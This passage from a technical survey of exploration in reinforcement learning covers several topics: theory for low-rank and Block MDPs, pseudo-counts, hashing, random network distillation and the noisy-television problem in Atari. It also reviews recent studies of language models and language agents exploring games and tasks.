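*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives an algorithm for low-rank MDPs, Opt-AC, that uses only supervised learning. In each round it fits a model of the transitions to its data and adds a bonus for situations the data cover poorly. Then, working back from the last step, it uses regression to estimate how well each action would do if followed by the policy already chosen for the later steps, and picks the best action. Earlier algorithms needed a planner for the learned model. The best known way to build one from supervised learning requires an error of about ε²/(A·C)^(2H), where C measures how well a given sampling distribution covers the relevant states. For A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and the ideal value C = 1, that is about 10^-26. Evaluating a fixed policy to the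 same accuracy requires an error of about ε²/H², or 2.5 × 10^-5.

Opt-AC needs H⁵d³A²·log |Θ|/ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors, where Θ is the class of models. This improves the previous best bound by a factor of d. The result is compatible with the hard locks because Opt-AC makes stronger assumptions. Θ must contain a correct model of the whole next observation, and the supervised learner must be able to fit it. For an agent with a camera, that model must generate images. The regressions also rely on the sampling distribution that determines C. Huang and colleagues suggest that it can be uniform over the possible states, but a uniform distribution over 84 × 84 images produces almost nothing but static, so C would be enormous. A larger C does not increase the number of episodes, but it requires the regressions to be more accurate.

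A practical variant was tested on six standard control tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, where the input is usually a short list of positions and speeds. With the exploration bonus, it scored best on two of the six. On a four-legged walker, the bonus lowered its average score from 2,701 to 1,910, while the standard method SAC scored 2,081. These experiments are better evidence for the learned representation than for the exploration.

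A second advance removes the need for any oracle when the designer already knows the environment's features. In a linear Bellman complete problem, applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any linear function of the features gives another linear function. Earlier algorithms for these problems needed only polynomially many samples, but they searched over sets of value functions much as OLIVE does. The usual exploration bonus fails because it is a quadratic function of the features, so adding it to the Bellman equation makes the result nonlinear.

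*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, H and 1/ε when there are finitely many actions and the agent can list them. At each step, the algorithm looks for policies that lead to feature directions it has not yet seen, of which there can be at most d. Because transitions are deterministic, the regressions used in this search have no noise, so their solutions are exact and errors do not build up from step to step. After this search, the algorithm estimates the rewards, which may be random, and plans. The initial state may also be random.

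When transitions are random, the known polynomial-time methods need extra assumptions or, in one case, take time exponential in the number of actions. The algorithm also does not learn features. It would solve the flickering lock if someone supplied features that show whether the agent is alive, but those features already contain the decoder.

### Seeing the latent state during training

A simulator generates each image from a latent state, so its designers can show the agent that state during training, even if the finished policy will receive only images. In a Block MDP, the agent can then explore the latent states with a method such as R-MAX and use them as labels for its images, which makes learning the decoder an ordinary regression problem. In the puzzle with the secret string, the agent now receives b directly, so the noise falls from 49.98 per cent to 49 per cent.

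*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof by Cai and others (2024) that seeing the latent state during training helps in environments where the last L observations and actions together determine that state. A learner that sees the state in training needs only polynomial samples and time, while one that doesn't can need on the order of A^L samples. In the lock with the blank screen, an agent that sees during training whether it is alive can learn the right actions as quickly as in the plain lock and then repeat them from memory, whereas other agents have to try the action sequences one by one. However, the polynomial bound grows with the number of distinct observations, so an agent with a camera still needs a function class.

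The usual way to use the extra information is to train an expert that sees the latent state, then a second policy that imitates it from observations. This can fail, for example because an expert that always knows what is behind a door never looks, so its imitator doesn't learn to look either. Song and colleagues also studied milder failures, in Block MDPs where each observation has a small probability δ of being arbitrary. If latent transitions are deterministic, an imitator that remembers enough recent frames loses only about δ in reward, because earlier observations make up for a bad one. If transitions are random, earlier observations may give little information about the present state, and the imitator's behaviour can differ from the expert's by an amount of order δH, however many frames it remembers.

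Their experiments with simulated walking robots are consistent with this. Without motor noise, imitating an expert step by step gave better results in less time than ordinary reinforcement learning on observations. With motor noise, ordinary reinforcement learning did better, especially at higher noise levels.

### Are natural images this hard?

The hard environments contain encrypted bits, whereas camera images are not encrypted. Golowich and colleagues raise a similar objection to older results, which proved that training neural networks is intractable in the worst case even though people routinely train them successfully. This is why they compare exploration with regression instead of asking whether exploration is hard on its own. But the objection also applies to their comparison. In photographs, different situations often look different, and a learner may be able to sort them without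 labels. They mention an earlier algorithm that explores Block MDPs using only a clustering method, assuming that the images of each latent state form a separate cluster.

That assumption is doubtful for images too, because a change in light affects pixel distances more than the nine-pixel key does. The agent could still discover the key by comparing images from before and after its own actions, and the cryptographic constructions give no reason to think this is hard for ordinary scenes. Experiments with HOMER and BRIEE also suggest that it is feasible, though they used only synthetic observations.

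The theorem about pairs of images is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on encryption. For almost any class of decoders, including one built from ordinary image networks, a method that explores every Block MDP in the class must be able to solve two-context regression for that class. A particular game can be much easier than the class as a whole, for instance if its latent transitions are deterministic, as in many visual grid-world benchmarks. In such games, predicting labels from single images is enough in theory if the agent chooses the labels well.

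## How do practical agents explore from images and text?

HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK have guarantees, but people who train agents on game screens mostly use a simpler approach. They add a small extra reward to a standard deep learning method whenever the agent reaches something it has rarely met. This exploration bonus comes from tabular methods, such as a variant of Strehl and Littman's interval estimation that adds β/√N to the estimated reward of a state-action pair, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the pair and β sets the size of the bonus. With camera images N is almost always 0, so the designer has to find something else to count.

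For years the standard test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game. To leave the first of the 24 rooms on the first level, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Most agents that explored with random actions scored close to zero.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived a count from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible frame on the basis of the frames so far. Let ρ be the probability it assigns to frame x, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to x after one more sight of x. Now pretend that these numbers come from a table that has recorded x N̂ times among n̂ frames. Then

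ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the second gives N̂ · (ρ′ − ρ)/ρ = 1 − ρ′, and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

This is the pseudo-count N̂, which is large when a frame is familiar, meaning that seeing it once more hardly raises its probability. When the density model is a table of frame frequencies, N̂ equals the ordinary count. For example, a frame that made up 3 of 10 frames has ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, and the formula gives 3. In general, a frame seen N times in n frames has ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). The numerator is then N(n − N)/(n(n + 1)) and the denominator is (n − N)/(n(n + 1)), so the ratio is N.

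A model that generalises also gives useful counts to frames the agent has never seen. In the flickering lock, suppose the model keeps one table for the part of the picture that shows the state and one for each of the 20 flickering pixels, and multiplies their probabilities. After 10,000 frames, 100 of which showed the live state at step 6, a new picture of that state has a pseudo-count of about 84. A picture of a state the agent has never reached has a pseudo-count of 0. With k flickering pixels and a state that makes up a share p of n frames, the pseudo-count is roughly n/(1/p + k − 1). With 1,000 flickering pixels, the same state gets a count of only 9, and a state that filled half of all frames gets 10. Irrelevant detail thus gives familiar and fairly rare states similar counts, and only states the agent has seen a handful of times still have clearly lower ones.

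For Atari, Bellemare and colleagues shrank each frame to 42 × 42 pixels with eight shades of grey and predicted every pixel from four of its neighbours. They first tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew in step with the real number of crossings, though it was only a fraction of that number. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position.

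Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new frame and 0.005 for one seen a hundred times. They cite a proof that a bonus shrinking like 1/N, without the square root, explores too little for a PAC guarantee. They added the bonus to DQN, a network that estimates Q-values from the screen. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two without the bonus, and averaged 2,461 points. After 100 million frames it averaged 3,439, and the best run reached 6,600.

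On other games the bonus had mixed results. With another learning algorithm, A3C, the version without the bonus had the best average score on 26 of 60 games after 200 million frames, and the version with it had the best on 24. On Up and Down, the bonus cut the score from about 34,000 to 8,700. Random actions explore many Atari games well enough, and in those games a reward for novelty can distract the agent from the score.

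*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tests how much the quality of the density model matters by replacing the simple model with a neural network. The network must never give a frame a lower probability after seeing it, or the formula produces a negative count. It must also learn more and more slowly, because if it always moved one per cent of the way toward the latest frame, N̂ could never exceed 99, however often the frame appeared. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a later variant by Martin and others, which applies the density model to features of the frame instead of its pixels.

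### Hash codes and random networks

Agents can count with less compute by giving every frame a short code and counting the codes. *#Exploration* (2016) does this with SimHash. The designer picks k random directions in the space of images, or of features computed from them, and each of the code's k bits records whether the frame's dot product with one of those directions is positive or negative. Two frames at angle θ to each other differ in any given bit with probability θ/π, so similar frames tend to share a code. A larger k separates frames more finely.

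No single k works for the 84 × 84 image with the key, for the same reason that pixel distances failed earlier. Suppose the image is black and white, coded as +1 and −1, and k is 32. Taking the key changes nine pixels, and the images before and after still get the same code about 48 per cent of the time. If noise flips 5 per cent of the pixels, the code changes more than 99 per cent of the time. The designer can filter the image before hashing it, but then has to decide which details matter. Some bonuses for Montezuma's Revenge used codes taken directly from the game emulator's memory, and even the agents trained with those bonuses scored below the human average.

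*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses prediction error instead of counts. Its method, RND, passes each frame through a network with fixed random weights, which outputs a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's own frames to reproduce those numbers, and its squared error on a frame is the bonus. Networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is large for unfamiliar frames and falls as the agent returns to them. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it grew.

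The designer also has to decide whether the bonuses end when the agent loses the game. If they do, an agent that might die trying a difficult jump risks losing all future bonuses, so it learns to avoid risk. But if ordinary rewards also continued past the end of the game, the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. Burda and colleagues therefore estimated the two kinds of reward separately, cut off only the ordinary ones at the end of a game, and added the estimates. Bellemare's group had run into the same issue with their A3C agent, which averaged 143 points when every lost life ended the episode and 1,127 when it didn't.

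RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 1.97 billion frames, about a year of play at 60 frames per second. The average human scores 4,753, and the same learning method without an exploration bonus reached 2,497. One longer RND run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game score, found more than half of the rooms. RND also beat the human average on Venture, but on Pitfall!, where positive rewards are extremely rare, it never found one.

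*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) is a successor that also trains the target network, so that the target's output depends less on chance. In its quick tests on Montezuma's Revenge, a predictor with more layers than the target did better.

### The noisy television

A popular alternative to RND rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next frame. This fails if the environment contains a source of randomness, such as a television showing static. Static is unpredictable, so the error never falls, and the agent can get more reward by watching the television than by exploring. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

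Burda and colleagues observed an agent doing the equivalent in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next frame kept crossing back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the agent could not predict whether its next step would cross it, and the two rooms look entirely different, so each crossing produced a large error. This agent averaged 400 points, far fewer than an agent with no bonus.

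RND avoids the trap because its predictor learns to match a fixed function of the frame it is given, rather than to predict what comes next. The predictor can in principle represent this function exactly, so apart from imperfections in training, its error should stay high only on frames unlike those it was trained on.

But although this removes the unpredictability of static, it doesn't reduce its variety. Each static image is an input the predictor has never seen, so the bonus falls only as fast as the predictor learns to copy the target on static in general. Hash codes handle static even worse, because a black-and-white image of pure static gets a practically random code, and there are 4.3 billion possible 32-bit codes. Methods that learn features by predicting the agent's own actions, such as PPE, can ignore a television that the agent does not control.

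Even without static, a novelty bonus can reward behavior that isn't useful. Once RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they began to jump back and forth over a moving skull and to step on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent keeps getting a bonus for them.

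### What the bonus leaves out of R-MAX

In R-MAX, the agent can trust its estimate after m trials, but a bonus has no such threshold. A pseudo-count of 84 means the agent has often seen similar frames, but the network's value estimate for them may still be wrong. Bellemare and colleagues noted that DQN learns much more slowly than their density model, so the bonus can fade before the network has learned how to return to those frames.

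Agents with a novelty bonus also do not plan. R-MAX can plan a route to an action it has never tried, but a bonus agent must reach a new state by chance before it can receive a bonus there and learn to return. This can be enough on the lock. An agent that has learned to survive five steps has a one-in-four chance of reaching step 6 with a random action, and the bonus there reinforces the right action. But on the longest locks that Misra and colleagues tested, agents with a novelty bonus failed and HOMER succeeded.

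The last room of the first level in Montezuma's Revenge lies behind two locked doors, and agents that rely on chance and a novelty bonus have difficulty reaching it. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and opening a door gives an immediate reward. To finish, the player must leave two easy doors closed and carry the keys to the end. RND agents rarely did so, because nothing new happens while a key stays unused. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

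The tabular proofs also apply to pseudo-counts only when the density model is a table, because pseudo-counts are then true counts. Bellemare and colleagues expected similar results for models that generalise, but did not prove any.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and others presented in 2019, gives an agent a way to return to promising places, which bonuses lack. It shrinks each frame to a tiny picture and groups frames that then look the same into one cell. It keeps a saved copy of the game for every cell, picks a promising cell, loads its copy, and plays at random from there. E3 similarly travels to unknown territory and then wanders, but it has to plan the route, while Go-Explore loads a saved game. An agent in the physical world cannot do that. A later phase trains a network to repeat the best routes under random disturbances. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's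 Revenge, and more than 650,000 when the designers added knowledge of the game, such as how to read the room number from the screen.

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) returned to bonuses. It combined RND with a second bonus for frames that are new within the current episode, and it chose among policies that explored to different degrees based on how well each had recently performed. It was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or over 40 years of play. Two years later, a DeepMind successor achieved the same result with about 200 times fewer frames.

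| Montezuma's Revenge | Year | Frames | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with pseudo-counts (Bellemare and colleagues) | 2016 | 100 million | 3,439 |
| PPO without a bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2018 | 1.97 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for unpredictable next frames (Burda and colleagues) | 2018 | 1.97 billion | 400 |
| PPO with RND (Burda and colleagues) | 2018 | 1.97 billion | 8,152 |
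| The same with 1,024 parallel games | 2018 | 16 billion | 10,070 |

### Starting with knowledge

A person who sees Montezuma's Revenge for the first time recognises a key, a door and a skull, and guesses what each is for. The agents above start with random weights, so they don't know what a key is. Large models pretrained on text and images already have such knowledge. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models from 2023 and 2024 explore without further training.

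They began with slot machines whose levers pay out with unknown probabilities, and compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 with two classical bandit algorithms. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The models often settled early on a poor lever when told to maximise reward by pulling the best one. They explored more when told to find out which lever was best, and GPT-4 did best of the four. With two levers, GPT-4 was competitive with the classical algorithms when the probabilities differed by 0.4 or more, but it struggled when the difference was 0.2. By the 1/ε² rule, a difference of 0.2 takes four times as many pulls to detect as one of 0.4.

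In a 5 × 5 grid with a visible goal, every model reached the goal in at least 95 per cent of episodes. When the goal was hidden in a random cell, success ranged from 27 to 86 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. The models often returned to cells they had already searched, even though the prompt listed all their earlier moves. A tabular agent would avoid these repeat visits by keeping a list of the 25 cells.

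Sasso and colleagues gave GPT-4o (August 2024) four recent frames from an Atari game and the list of possible actions. They compared its score with those that Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, reached after different amounts of training.

| Game | GPT-4o, no training | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
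| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |

In Freeway, GPT-4o recognised at once that the chicken should go up. In Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly described the goal of fetching the key but mistimed the jumps and never scored. Sasso and colleagues call this the "knowing–doing gap", a term an earlier benchmark had used for the game NetHack. In Venture, the model lacked the knowledge as well, because it did not recognise the small pink square as its own character.

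One response is to use the pretrained model to guide a learner that otherwise controls the game. Sasso and colleagues let GPT-4o take over from a PPO agent at random moments for a few steps at a time. On Freeway, the combination learned much faster over 100,000 steps than PPO alone or PPO with RND. They chose Freeway because GPT-4o was known to choose the right actions there, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical gain. They also describe two other uses of language models. Motif rewards a NetHack agent for events that a language model rates as interesting, and Intelligent Go-Explore uses GPT-4 to choose which saved state to return to.

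### Coverage by the base model

Reinforcement learning applied to a pretrained language model has its own exploration problem. The usual procedure samples several attempts at a task and makes the successful ones more likely, so the model does not change if every attempt fails.

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*. On a set of hard programming problems, the small open model Qwen3-4B solved 69 per cent at least once in 2,048 attempts, and further attempts added almost nothing. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 64 per cent on the first attempt. Training had made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but had not enabled it to solve new ones.

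Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theory of this limit. It is based on coverage, which compares how often a near-optimal policy gives an answer with how often the base model does. If there is a single right answer, this ratio is one divided by the base model's probability of producing it. They prove that the running time of any algorithm that can use the base model only by sampling from it must grow with this ratio. The number of rewards needed does not have to grow, so poor coverage is mainly a computational obstacle. They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that matches this lower bound. It draws many answers from the base model and observes rewards for only a small, varied selection of them.

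Success in the lock depends strongly on coverage. A base model that picks the right action with probability 0.9 at every step opens the lock in 12 per cent of attempts. At 0.5 it succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is still a million times better than random play. A confident but mistaken model might give the right action a probability of only 0.05, and its chance of success is then about 10^-26, far worse than random. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, an algorithm that explores over several turns depends only on coverage at each step. In the lock, with a probability of 0.5, an agent that can tell whether it is still alive needs about two tries per step, or about 40 in all, instead of a million.

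### Training language agents to explore

The method of Szot and colleagues improves coverage by varying the agent's strategy more than its actions. The model first writes a short strategy, sampled at a high temperature, and then produces an action that follows it, sampled at a lower one. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more probable. Random variation in actions alone often makes no meaningful difference. In one phone task, the agent had to change a file's extension from .md to .txt, which it could do only through a drop-down menu. With ordinary sampling, it tapped slightly different points on the file name, while varied strategies led it to tap all over the dialogue box, including the menu. After a failure, the prompt may also include the failed strategy and a request for a different one.

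With this method the first-attempt success rate on the programming problems rose to 73 per cent, higher than the base model had reached in 2,048 attempts. On unseen tasks, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 29 to 22 per cent in programming, 37 to 22 on an Android phone, 61 to 46 in a simulated household and 67 to 49 in tool use. Szot and colleagues tested an RND bonus for novel outputs on the programming problems, and it did worse than no bonus. The method still needs a source of strategies, however, and the success rate of a version of the model with 600 million parameters stayed near zero with or without them.

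*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents explore when they have no task. It placed them in three text environments (a household, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game) for up to 100 steps and measured the share of important places, objects and possible interactions each agent discovered. In results from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent on average, GPT-4.1 49.3 per cent and Qwen3-4B 28.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

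Training on tasks alone made exploration worse. The share of items Qwen3-4B discovered fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent, presumably because the training rewarded going straight for the goal. Ye and colleagues then alternated ordinary task training with episodes in which the reward was the share of items discovered. The resulting agent solved 77.2 per cent of tasks, against 73.9 per cent after task training alone, and 79.5 per cent if it could first explore and write notes for itself. Exploring before a task helped only when it was done well. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the success rate of an untrained Qwen3-4B by 8.6 points, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. Computing the exploration reward also requires a list of what there is to find in the training environments, though not in the ones the agent meets later.

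LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), needs no such list. It gives the agent three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting point, and lets it write a reflection between them. A success in a later attempt also counts toward the actions of earlier ones, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt in between. The agent can therefore be rewarded for a failed attempt that reveals something useful, which could never happen with ε-greedy exploration on the lock. The table compares the success rates (in per cent) of Qwen3-4B trained with LaMer and with the strongest ordinary training method.

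| | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, LaMer | Within three, ordinary | Within three, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (a simulated store) | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt and better on later ones, as expected if it used the first to gather information. It also did better on kinds of household tasks that were not in its training, scoring 81 per cent against 58 on one and 50 against 36 on another. Training took about twice as long because the three attempts cannot run in parallel.

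### Environments that no text describes

Prior knowledge can replace search only where it is correct. If someone sets each step of the lock by rolling a four-sided die, an agent's chance of opening it on the first attempt is 4^-20, whatever the agent has read. A way of exploring can still carry over, such as recording which actions have failed in which state and returning to the first untried action. An agent that does this consistently needs at most 61 attempts on the plain lock. In the grid experiment, the models of 2023 and 2024 did not do it consistently even when given the full record.

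*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that consist of symbols rather than language, including a sliding-number game, a slippery frozen lake and a 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube. Its method, SCOUT, explores with neural networks of about 10,000 parameters, which learn each game from scratch by ordinary trial and error. SCOUT then converts the games they play into text, trains a language model to imitate them, and finally trains that model further with reinforcement learning.

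Qwen2.5-3B reached an average score of 0.86 this way, compared with 0.38 with reinforcement learning alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.60 without any training on the tasks, so the comparison with reinforcement learning alone is fairer. The differences between tasks are more informative than the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97 per cent of small Sudokus but 16 per cent of cubes that were three turns from solved. One of the small networks solved 91 per cent of those cubes.

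None of these small networks used R-MAX, pseudo-counts or any other deliberate exploration. A cube three turns from solved is a lock with three steps, and with a dozen possible turns at each step, there are only 1,728 sequences to try. The exploration phase for this task took ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the whole procedure used 9.6 hours of graphics-processor time instead of 24. Trial and error is practical when a simulated move takes almost no time or compute and the reward is three moves away. It would be much slower for a robot that has to make each move with a real arm.
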